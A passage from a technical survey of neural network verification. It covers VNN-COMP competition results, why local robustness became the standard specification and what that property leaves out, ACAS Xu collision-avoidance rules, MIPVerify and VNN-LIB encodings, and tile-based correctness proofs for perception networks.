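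SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and answers "holds" if it finds no violation, so its answer is not a proof. The competition scored 1,122 of its "holds" answers as correct. The organizers usually don't know the true answer, so they count "holds" as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. They would eventually like to require a proof that others can check.

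Rounding affected the ranking too. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, so they calculated a second ranking that accepted a counterexample if it missed by at most a millionth. There, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600, meaning no tool beat it on any benchmark, and nnenum moved ahead of NNV. SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 because the newly accepted counterexamples refuted more of its claims.

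### The 2026 competition

In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, so the maximum score was 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and a simple one for comparison.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
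| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The leader solved about 94% of the problems. NeuralSAT solved almost as many as PyRAT but lost points for wrong answers. NNV came fifth and CORA sixth, followed by Bright and n2v, a new Python version of NNV. ACT, nnenum, SobolBox and Agate took the last four places.

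Vibecheck was new in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. No other tool refuted any of its answers, which is encouraging but does not prove its code is sound.

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the leading tool but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that attacks find most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, and that branching helps mainly with proofs. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and has results for only 17 benchmarks.

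The competition's benchmarks are not a neutral sample of problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track, one of them with outside collaborators, and other entrants proposed some too. Entrants can also tune most tools for each benchmark. The ranking might therefore differ for a new kind of network.

### The size of networks in 2026

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A few of the benchmarks show that a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

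| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |
| Image generators with a distance estimator | Up to 68 million | 5 | 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | 32 |
| Residual, small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| Vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |

Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to all of the image's inputs, while others allow changes to only a single pixel. α,β-CROWN must have solved at least one of these problems, because it scored more than 2,300, the maximum for a tool with no points on one benchmark. This doesn't show that it can prove the network robust on typical images.

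Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are still hard to verify. The two in the competition have two or three layers. Their designers kept them small and replaced one standard operation to make verification easier. The problems allow each pixel to change by only 1/255.

For ordinary image classifiers, results on CIFAR-10 photographs can be roughly compared with those from 2019. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which there is a proof of robustness.

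| ε | Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2019 | 60.86% | 49.80% | 0.36% |
| 2/255 | 2026 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 8/255 | 2019 | 27.07% | 22.40% | 0.31% |
| 8/255 | 2026 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

The 2019 rows show the networks of Tjeng and colleagues, and the 2026 rows show two of the networks that Kaulen tested with α,β-CROWN. Better training probably explains much of the gain, since accuracy on unaltered images also rose. The undecided share is higher in 2026 despite the faster verifier. Kaulen argues that exact verification is increasingly limiting progress, because a more robust network is of limited use if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time.

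## Why robustness became the usual property

Researchers first verified controllers, not image classifiers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to networks that steer autonomous systems, and places robustness and other properties defined from sample data later. The oldest benchmark is an aircraft collision-avoidance controller with five inputs. The engineers who designed the software could write nine rules for it because each input is a physical quantity, such as a distance or an angle, and an engineer can tell which advice would be dangerous in which situation.

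Robustness became the usual property gradually. In 2017, Lomuscio and Maganti checked a pole-balancing controller while Tjeng and colleagues were checking classifiers of digits and photographs. Work on classifiers soon dominated and still does. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls local robustness the most widely studied property, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most existing work uses it as the specification.

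### What a robustness query needs

A pixel means little by itself, so nobody can write rules for a digit classifier the way engineers wrote them for the aircraft. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) argues, much as Bollig did about pictures of dogs, that such rules would be no easier to write than a program that solves the task. A robustness query avoids this problem because it needs only a labelled example and a radius. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool for writing richer specifications, says the field focuses on robustness because specifying what a network should do with images or text is often impractical or impossible, while robustness remains well defined.

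This explains why researchers don't verify that an image classifier is fully correct, but not why they chose robustness over other properties that can be formalised. Bollig mentions fairness, for example, which requires that a network ignore sensitive features when it assigns credit or jobs.

One advantage of robustness is that a short program can generate a query from every example in a test set. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes a case from the space industry in which two networks classify anomalies from histograms. The specification sets an interval around each value of a data point and requires the target class to keep the highest score, so nobody had to define an anomaly. Rules for controllers, by contrast, take experts time to write. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) notes that VNN-COMP includes expert-written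 specifications for networks that choose video quality or control internet congestion, but that the quality and relevance of these specifications remain unclear.

Ease of solving explains less of why robustness became the usual property. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, which verifiers handle well, but a controller rule that gives a range for each input also defines a box. The shape therefore explains the choice of norm better than the choice of property. Geng and colleagues note that verification researchers seldom use ℓ2 because it takes more computation. ℓ2 is common among researchers who use randomized smoothing, a different method that usually gives ℓ2 guarantees. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes a vote among the resulting labels. The small size of the ℓ∞ box does favor robustness, because it leaves most ReLUs stable.

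Adversarial examples made robustness an urgent concern. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that an imperceptible change to an image could alter an accurate network's answer. Others then fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and used patches to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness by 2024. Many of these papers proposed defences, and each defence needed an evaluation that the next attack would not overturn.

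Verification and training then reinforced each other. Attack-based training came before most verifiers, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues, newer training methods often borrow from verification, and the resulting networks are quicker to verify. Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is useful mainly for networks trained with it in mind, because exact verification of other networks is so slow.

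Alberti and colleagues report that VNN-LIB, the standard file format, was designed around the community's focus on local robustness. They describe a specification as a range for each input, a range for each output, and comparisons between outputs. The aircraft rules also fit this format, so it is not restricted to robustness. But it has no way to refer to a dataset or an image, so even robustness specifications are long. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a one-line mathematical definition takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB for a digit classifier. A program can easily write such a file, but the format gives little help to a person who wants to state a new kind of rule by hand.

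### Is the radius arbitrary?

Neither the image nor the network determines which radius to check. In *Position*, which questions the security value of robustness proofs, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that a radius of 2 means little unless you know how the data are spaced, because every other sample might lie within that distance, or none might.

For a single image, a verifier can avoid choosing a perturbation size by computing the minimum adversarial distortion. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses a closely related quantity, the maximal safe radius, which is the distance from the image to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Summarizing a whole test set still requires averaging these distances or choosing a cutoff, and readers need a sense of scale to interpret either result.

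An arbitrary radius can still give a fair ranking of networks if the dataset, norm and radius are the same for all of them. This is an advantage over rules written for one application. Cullen and colleagues themselves cite VNN-COMP as a model for comparing methods, although it leaves out randomized smoothing.

The data also limit how large ε can be. If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and no network can give the right label throughout both. For pixels between 0 and 1, the limit cannot exceed 0.5, because a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image. A network robust at that radius around both a 3 and an 8 would have to give the grey image both labels.

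### When the true label changes

Problems begin at radii well below 0.5. At 0.4, a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and the black background can brighten to 0.4, which makes it possible to erase part of one digit and sketch another. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether this is enough to change what people see. For each MNIST image, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the radius. They also made some examples by hand. They counted the label as changed only if more than 70% of the people they asked chose the same new digit.

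| Radius | Made by | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

They then tested the images on a network proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of the test set at a radius of 0.4. Its labels matched people's on 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but it required the network to keep labeling an image "3" after the image had been changed into a 5.

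Tjeng and colleagues found exact error rates for digit networks at radii of 0.3 and 0.4, but a network that followed human judgement perfectly would also fail many of the robustness checks at those radii. Some of the failures they counted may therefore reflect a flaw in the robustness property rather than in the networks.

Using a smaller radius reduces the problem but doesn't necessarily remove it. The usual limits for color photographs, 2/255 and 8/255, are far too small to turn a dog into a cat. But Tramèr and colleagues found that on MNIST, even networks trained for radii below 0.1 were more likely than undefended ones to miss a real change of digit. They acknowledge that their examples come from MNIST, which they say was the only dataset on which networks had become strongly robust. They expect the same conflict on harder tasks once researchers can train networks for larger radii.

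### Distance and similarity

Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch clearly visible, so any radius large enough to include the noisy image also includes the one with the pineapple.

A better distance would be very hard to find. If a distance always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, we could classify any image perfectly by keeping one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. We therefore can't avoid the difficulty of defining a 7 by defining similarity to a given 7 instead.

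Mangal and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion from the same difficulty. If nobody can formalise similarity in general, a proof has to rely on a crude but exact substitute, such as a norm. One could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and the proof would depend on an unverified network. This is a good argument for using norms in proofs, but it does not make them better measures of similarity, so the radius has to stay small enough that inputs within it are still similar.

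### Changes that the ball leaves out

Mangal and colleagues describe norm balls as too weak a model of an attacker because real attackers need not keep their changes small. They also describe the model as too strong because it allows an attacker to change every pixel independently, which someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot do.

Ordinary changes can also fall outside the ball. If we shift a picture of a digit sideways by one pixel, some pixels at the edge of a stroke go from black to white, which changes their values by 1. The shifted picture is then outside every ℓ∞ ball with a radius below 1, although anyone would read it as the same digit.

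A guarantee in one norm also covers little in another. Cullen and colleagues work out the conversion. For a 784-pixel image, a proof with an ℓ2 radius of 2 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 2/√784, or about 0.071, because changing every pixel by that much produces an ℓ2 change of 2. In the other direction, a proof with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 0.1, since an attacker could put the whole change in one pixel.

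Mangal and colleagues reply that norm robustness is a minimal requirement. If an attacker can make every change in the ball, and others too, a network that fails inside the ball also fails against that attacker. The argument is sound for someone who can edit an image file, but it doesn't apply to the person with the sticker, who can't make every change in the ball. It also requires every input in the ball to have the same true label.

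Another reply is that the same methods can handle other sets of changes. MIPVerify already supports a family of blurs, and a uniform change in brightness would need only one variable, added to every pixel. For rotations, researchers bound the angle instead of the pixels. The new pixel values do not depend linearly on the angle, so a verifier needs an approximation or a different encoding. But each of these sets still starts from a known example, and someone has to decide in advance which changes matter. Mangal and colleagues also cite evidence that training for norm robustness sometimes improves robustness to other changes, though this is not guaranteed for any particular network.

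### From certified examples to new inputs

A classifier should work on the inputs it will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that nobody has a precise definition of this set, so people usually approximate it with small regions around known examples. Geng and colleagues call this "data as specification". *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls the approach "simple but extremely overfitted", since it covers little beyond the examples themselves.

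Geng and colleagues measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit. For every digit, even the closest pair was much more than 0.05 apart, the largest radius in VNN-COMP 2021. They report that balls around the training images cover 0% of the test images. Proving robustness in more balls would not help much at that radius. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers want to know about all the relevant balls, but most verifiers check them one at a time. The paper proposes verifying similar inputs in groups, which saves time but leaves the space between the balls uncovered.

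The share of certified images is still evidence about new ones, just as an opinion poll is evidence about people who weren't polled. Mangal and colleagues prove that the expected share of inputs that are both correct and certified is a lower bound on the network's accuracy against any attacker who stays within the radius, because the network classifies each such input correctly however the attacker alters it. The theorem assumes that inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant within ε of each input.

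For example, Tjeng and colleagues certified 95.62% of 10,000 test images for one digit-classifying network at a radius of 0.1. If those images are a random sample of the ones the network will be used on, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that at least 94.4% of all such images could be certified. This is much stronger than a test of accuracy, because it accounts for every attack within the radius. But as in ordinary testing, the inference to new images is statistical, and it fails if they come from a different distribution than the test set.

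A system could instead run the verifier on each new input and decline to answer when the check fails. The verifier would have to be fast, but Mangal and colleagues cite 2021 results in which leading verifiers needed up to five minutes per input to settle 80% of the queries on a small residual network.

Even a successful check does not show that the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues stress that an input can receive a certificate after an attacker has altered it. In the two-input network, suppose an attacker changes the input (0.8, 0.2), with label A, to (0.5, 0.7). The network answers B, and the check passes because the earlier branch-and-bound proof showed that the answer stays B within 0.2 of the altered input. This can happen because the attacker moved the input by 0.5, which is more than the radius. If the attacker had stayed within 0.2, a successful check would have guaranteed that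 the original input had the same label. Cullen and colleagues worry that users will hear "guaranteed" and forget this condition.

Geng and colleagues propose replacing the balls with activation patterns. For each digit, they record which ReLUs are on for at least 99% of that digit's training images and which are off for at least 99%. The other ReLUs can be either on or off. The pattern for the digit 1 fits 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, about 84%, and no test image of another digit. They used the verifier Marabou to prove that the network classifies every input that fits this pattern as a 1, however far the input is from any training image.

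This covers far more unseen images than the balls do, but the pattern comes from the network being tested. An input could have the pattern without looking like a 1, and the proof would still require the network to classify it as a 1. To judge the network by an independent standard, we would need a description of how the world produces the inputs.

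## Checking other linear rules on inputs and outputs

When a network's inputs are physical quantities, people can often state a rule for what the output should be. Unlike a robustness check, such a rule isn't centered on a particular example, but a verifier can check it with the same mixed-integer program if its conditions are linear.

The two-input network gives A the score max(0, x₁ − x₂) and B the score max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1. Suppose its designers want the label to be A whenever x₁ is at least x₂ + 0.2. The network is robust at (0.8, 0.2), where it correctly outputs A, but it breaks the rule at (1, 0.8), where A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.9. The robustness proof does not rule out this error because it covers only changes smaller than 0.25, and (1, 0.8) is 0.6 away.

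To check the rule, we replace the limit on the perturbation with the constraint x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.2 and look for a point where B scores at least as high as A. This happens in about 19% of the rule's region, wherever x₂ is 0.45 or more. The designers must then decide whether the network or the rule is wrong. If B is the right answer for large x₂, they should narrow the rule.

Suppose they add the condition that x₂ is at most 0.4. A leads by x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 when the second ReLU is off and by 0.9 − 2x₂ when it is on. In both cases the lead is at least 0.1, so the narrower rule holds with a margin of 0.1. Its region contains the whole square within 0.2 of (0.8, 0.2) and has 1.5 times the square's area.

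The larger region makes the proof slightly harder. The linear relaxation gives a lower bound of about −0.17 on A's lead, compared with −0.1 for the square. Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of the inputs, 0.2 to 1 for x₁ and 0 to 0.4 for x₂, so it gives a lower bound of −0.2 on x₁ − x₂ and classifies the first ReLU as unstable. A linear program can include the rule's condition x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.2, which proves that this ReLU is always on.

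### Rules for a collision-avoidance system

The best-known rules of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters rather than proof.

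Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's, in radians
- v_own, the aircraft's speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values. Each network outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score, unlike the classifiers discussed so far, which pick the class with the highest.

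Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules. Rule 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Its input conditions are

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

A counterexample must satisfy these conditions, and its score for "clear of conflict" must be no higher than any of the other four. These linear inequalities must all hold at once, so a single program can contain them.

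Rule 8 applies when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. The network must then advise either "clear of conflict" or weak left again, provided that

A linear rule can restrict a network's inputs to ranges such as 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200.

These conditions describe an intruder behind and to the right, flying in almost the same direction. In a counterexample, one of the three other advisories scores better than both permitted ones, so the verifier has three cases to check.

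The table shows results from Reluplex, the verifier Katz and colleagues built. Each time is the total over all the networks to which the rule applied.

| Rule | Situation and required output | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 |
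| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear" | 42 proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 refuted | 11.1 |
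| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 proved | 5.5 |

The counterexample to rule 8 revealed a real fault in the network, whose output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 refutations of rule 2 were acceptable because the rule was too strict. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

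The rules also differ greatly in how many inputs they cover. The input region for rule 3 is about one 40-millionth the size of the region for rule 7. Reluplex needed about 11 minutes per network to prove rule 3, but it could not settle rule 7.

Today's tools settle all of these questions quickly. The 2025 competition applied the first four rules to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, making 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved every problem, including rule 7, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT solved all but one. Faster hardware cannot explain all of the improvement since 2017, because nnenum ran without a GPU. However, the problems have been public for years, so developers have had time to tune their tools for them.

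### MIPVerify's method without its interface

MIPVerify's main function has no way to state the aircraft rules directly. Liu and colleagues show that the underlying method has no such restriction. Their Julia package NeuralVerification.jl contains simplified versions of many verifiers, which they wrote for teaching and comparison. In their version of MIPVerify, the user supplies a network, a box of inputs and a set of allowed outputs. The program then does the following:

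1. Create a variable for each input and each unit in the network, and a binary variable for each ReLU.
2. Require the input to lie in the box.
3. Require the output to lie outside the allowed set.
4. Bound every ReLU's input by interval arithmetic and encode the ReLUs with the constraints that Tjeng and colleagues use.
5. Minimize the ℓ∞ distance between the input and the center of the box.

The rule is violated if the program has a solution and holds otherwise. The box of allowed inputs can have a different width in each dimension and need not be centered on a known example.

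The allowed outputs must form the complement of a polytope, which means everything outside a region bounded by flat sides. This is because the solver searches among the forbidden outputs, and linear constraints joined by "and" can describe them only if they form a single convex region. Rule 3 meets this requirement because its forbidden outputs, those in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, are defined by four inequalities.

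Robustness fits this version less well, because the outputs in which some wrong label ties or wins do not form a convex region. The user has to run one program for each wrong label, which the original MIPVerify avoids by encoding the maximum of the wrong scores. Liu and colleagues describe a similar solution for any set of linear output conditions Cy ≤ d. The user can add layers to the network that compute the largest entry of Cy − d, then require it to be zero or less. ReLUs can compute this maximum, as in Bollig's first network.

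The distance in step 5 is left over from robustness checking and has little meaning for a general rule. For the original rule in the two-input network, the box is the whole domain and its center is (0.5, 0.5). The nearest counterexample is (0.65, 0.45), where A and B tie, so the program would report a violation at a distance of 0.15. That distance is of no use to the designers, because the rule does not cover (0.5, 0.5). They need only the verdict and the counterexample, and a solver could find both without minimizing anything.

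In an early test of mixed-integer programming on the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues ran Gurobi on eight simple queries about whether an output could reach a certain value, with a limit of four hours for each. Gurobi solved three in about a second and ran out of time on the other five, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. These results are weak evidence against MIPVerify's encoding, because Katz and colleagues used one very large constant for every ReLU instead of computed bounds. The same choice later made Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifier over a thousand times slower to verify.

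### Writing a rule in VNN-LIB

The following query, in the standard VNN-LIB format, checks the narrower rule for the two-input network. `X_0` and `X_1` stand for x₁ and x₂, and `Y_0` and `Y_1` for the scores of A and B.

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0))
(assert (<= X_0 1))
(assert (>= X_1 0))
(assert (<= X_1 0.4))

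(assert (>= Y_0 0.2))
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

The operator comes first in each expression, so `(<= X_1 0.4)` means x₂ ≤ 0.4. The first four assertions set a range for each input. The fifth expresses the condition x₁ ≥ x₂ + 0.2 through A's score, which is at least 0.2 exactly when the condition holds. This makes the query usable with verifiers that accept only a box of inputs. The last assertion requires B to tie or win.

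Together, the assertions describe a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that none exists and the rule holds. If the result is "satisfiable", the rule is false, and the verifier must supply an input that breaks it. This query is unsatisfiable, but changing 0.4 to 1 makes it satisfiable, and (1, 0.8) is then one possible answer.

As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the person who writes the query has to negate the rule by hand. This is easy to get wrong. If the last line were written as `(>= Y_0 Y_1)`, the verifier would search for inputs where A wins or ties. It would return "satisfiable" and might give (0.8, 0.2), which the user could mistake for a violation. Negation also turns "and" into "or", so the query for rule 5 must require that at least one of the other four advisories scores no higher than strong right.

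Some rules need changes to the network as well. In one of the 2025 benchmarks, LinearizeNN, the limits on a controller's output depend on its input. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a layer that computes the required linear expressions. Another benchmark, ml4acopf, concerns electrical power grids, whose physics involves sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the proposers built the calculation into the network. A verifier that supports only ReLU networks cannot handle the resulting network.

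Better specification languages can remove some of this work. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) presents an algorithm that translates more readable specifications into VNN-LIB. The translation is difficult because VNN-LIB allows only a fixed set of variables for the network's inputs and outputs, while a specification may define many other quantities. For example, a rule might give a distance in feet when the network expects a rescaled number. The algorithm removes such intermediate variables.

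On 14 December 2025, Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format on *vnn-list*, a Google Groups mailing list for the field. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) criticizes the first version for having no formally defined syntax and for assuming a single network with one input and one output. Without exact definitions, nobody can formally prove that a verifier interprets a query correctly or that a program that generates queries preserves their meaning.

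### What the competition's benchmarks check

VNN-LIB's generality raises the question of how often people use it for anything besides robustness. The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks, and Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the proposers' descriptions of 22 of them. Sorted by the kind of property, they divide as follows:

| Kind of property | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness around known examples | 10 | Altered pixels, small camera movements, reworded sentences |
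| Other rules about the output | 7 | ACAS Xu, power grids, safety of controllers |
| Both | 1 | Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts |
| Artificial problems and tests of verifiers | 4 | Logic puzzles encoded as networks |
| No description | 3 | – |

Robustness is thus the largest group but not a majority. A few benchmarks are hard to classify. For example, the power-grid networks receive small changes to a known pattern of demand, as in a robustness check, but the predicted power flows and voltages must nearly satisfy physical limits, not just stay the same.

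The other six benchmarks in the second group check a variety of such rules. ACAS Xu has its advisory rules, and LinearizeNN checks that an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a simpler linear model. In cGAN, one network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network's estimate of the distance must roughly match the request. NN4Sys checks that errors stay within limits for networks that look up database records or estimate the size of query results. It also includes monotonicity rules, which compare two inputs.

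The remaining two benchmarks concern control systems over time. LSNC-ReLU checks a stability condition for a drone's controller. The condition uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must shrink as the drone approaches its steady state. Cersyve checks a network that certifies which states of a system are safe. Every certified state must meet the safety limits, and the system must remain in the certified set at the next step. The check covers the entire bounded state space, whereas most other benchmarks cover small regions, according to Cersyve's proposers.

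Robustness dominates more clearly if we count individual problems instead of benchmarks. In the regular track, six robustness benchmarks supply 1,832 problems, and five benchmarks with other rules supply 473. The robustness benchmark safeNLP alone supplies 1,080. It takes sentences that a user might send to a chatbot, generates rewordings of each, and checks the smallest box around their numerical representations.

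The other rules were no harder to check than robustness. α,β-CROWN solved all 473 problems with non-robustness rules, but only 64.5% of the robustness problems for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a fast verifier could already prove robust. Also, the networks in four of the five benchmarks with other rules have at most six inputs, while the CIFAR-100 networks have 3,072.

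### Splitting the input space

Verifying a wide region can be slow even when the network has only five inputs. Katz and colleagues also tested robustness on one of the aircraft networks. At one of their test points, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness for a distance of 0.01, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1, which is about 2,400 times as long as for 0.01.

Dividing the region into small boxes restores tight bounds, and the boxes need not be the same size. In what Liu and colleagues call interval refinement, the verifier first tries to prove the rule for the whole box. If that fails, it cuts the box in half along one input, such as the one with the widest range, and tries again on each half. It cuts only the undecided boxes further, so it uses small boxes only where the proof is difficult.

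The narrower rule for the two-input network shows how much this can help. Interval arithmetic cannot prove it for the whole region, but it can if we cut the range of x₁ into suitable strips. For x₁ up to 0.6, the sum x₁ + x₂ is never above 1, so B scores exactly 0.1. The rule's condition means that A scores at least 0.2, and one strip covers all of these inputs. For a strip that runs from a to a + w, with a at least 0.6, A scores at least a − 0.4 and B at most a + w − 0.5. A therefore leads by at least

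(a − 0.4) − (a + w − 0.5) = 0.1 − w.

Any strip narrower than 0.1 is narrow enough, so five strips of width 0.08 cover the rest. These six simple calculations prove the rule without a solver.

Narrowing the range of one input has a larger effect when the network has few inputs. Suppose a ReLU receives a weighted sum of the network's inputs, which all have the same weight and the same range. Halving one input's range narrows the range of the sum by 10% if there are five inputs, but by only 0.06% if there are 784.

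Having few inputs also limits how many combinations of ReLU states can occur. Fifty ReLUs have 2⁵⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10¹⁵. But if they form the first layer of a network with five inputs, each ReLU switches along a flat boundary in five-dimensional space, and 50 such boundaries divide the space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. No input produces most of the combinations, so a verifier can discard them once its bounds are tight enough. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs in an aircraft network, the bounds determined the state of all the others.

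Several competition tools can split either inputs or ReLUs. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks. CORA can split both at once, and α,β-CROWN supports both methods. For a small change to an image, splitting ReLUs is usually better because most ReLUs are already stable and there are too many pixels to split.

Verifying a network that takes images as input can involve only a few variables if another network generates the images. In LinearizeNN, the taxiing controller reads camera images, but the verification problem has only four inputs. Two describe the aircraft's position and heading on the taxiway, and two account for changes in the surroundings. A generator network turns these four numbers into an image for the controller, and the verifier treats both networks as one. The proof covers the images the generator can produce, which may differ from those a real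 camera would record.

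## Proving a perception network correct for every input of interest

The aircraft rules can use distances and angles because the network receives them as inputs. A perception network must compute such quantities from pixels or sensor readings. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Yichen Yang and Martin Rinard presented a way to specify the correct output for these networks and used it to prove an error bound for a small one. A later version of the paper adds a second case study.

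Their specification describes the scene, not the image. It has three parts:

- The state space S contains every state of the world in which the network should work.
- The observation process g gives, for each state s, the set g(s) of inputs that the sensor could record.
- The ground truth λ(s) is the quantity that the network should report in state s.

The precondition covers every input that some state in S can produce. The postcondition is that |f(x) − λ(s)| ≤ Δ whenever x is in g(s), where Δ is the tolerance. If the task is to estimate a camera's position from its picture, λ is trivial because the position is part of the state. The network has to compute the position from the picture, but the specification only requires rendering the picture from the position, which is ordinary computer graphics.

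When two states can produce the same input, Yang and Rinard measure the error against whichever true value is farther from the network's output. If a picture could come from a camera at position 3 or position 5, no network can guarantee an error below 1 for that picture.

### From tiles to an error bound

A state space usually contains infinitely many states, so Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, handles them in groups:

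1. Cut the state space into tiles that together cover all of it.
2. For each tile, find a range [l, u] that contains the true value for every state in the tile.
3. Find a box that contains every input the sensor could record from those states.
4. Use a verifier to find a range [l′, u′] that contains the network's output for every input in the box.
5. Compute the tile's error bound, e = max(u′ − l, u − l′).

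The formula compares the largest possible output with the smallest possible true value, and the smallest possible output with the largest possible true value. The largest e over all the tiles bounds the error across the whole state space, as long as the tiles leave no gaps and none of the ranges or boxes is too small.

For example, a lamp has brightness s between 0 and 1, and two sensors both read exactly s. A network computes 2x₁ − x₂ from their readings, so it always reports the right brightness. On the tile where s is between 0.4 and 0.5, the box lets each reading vary over that range separately, so the output ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 and the error bound is 0.2, although the network makes no errors.

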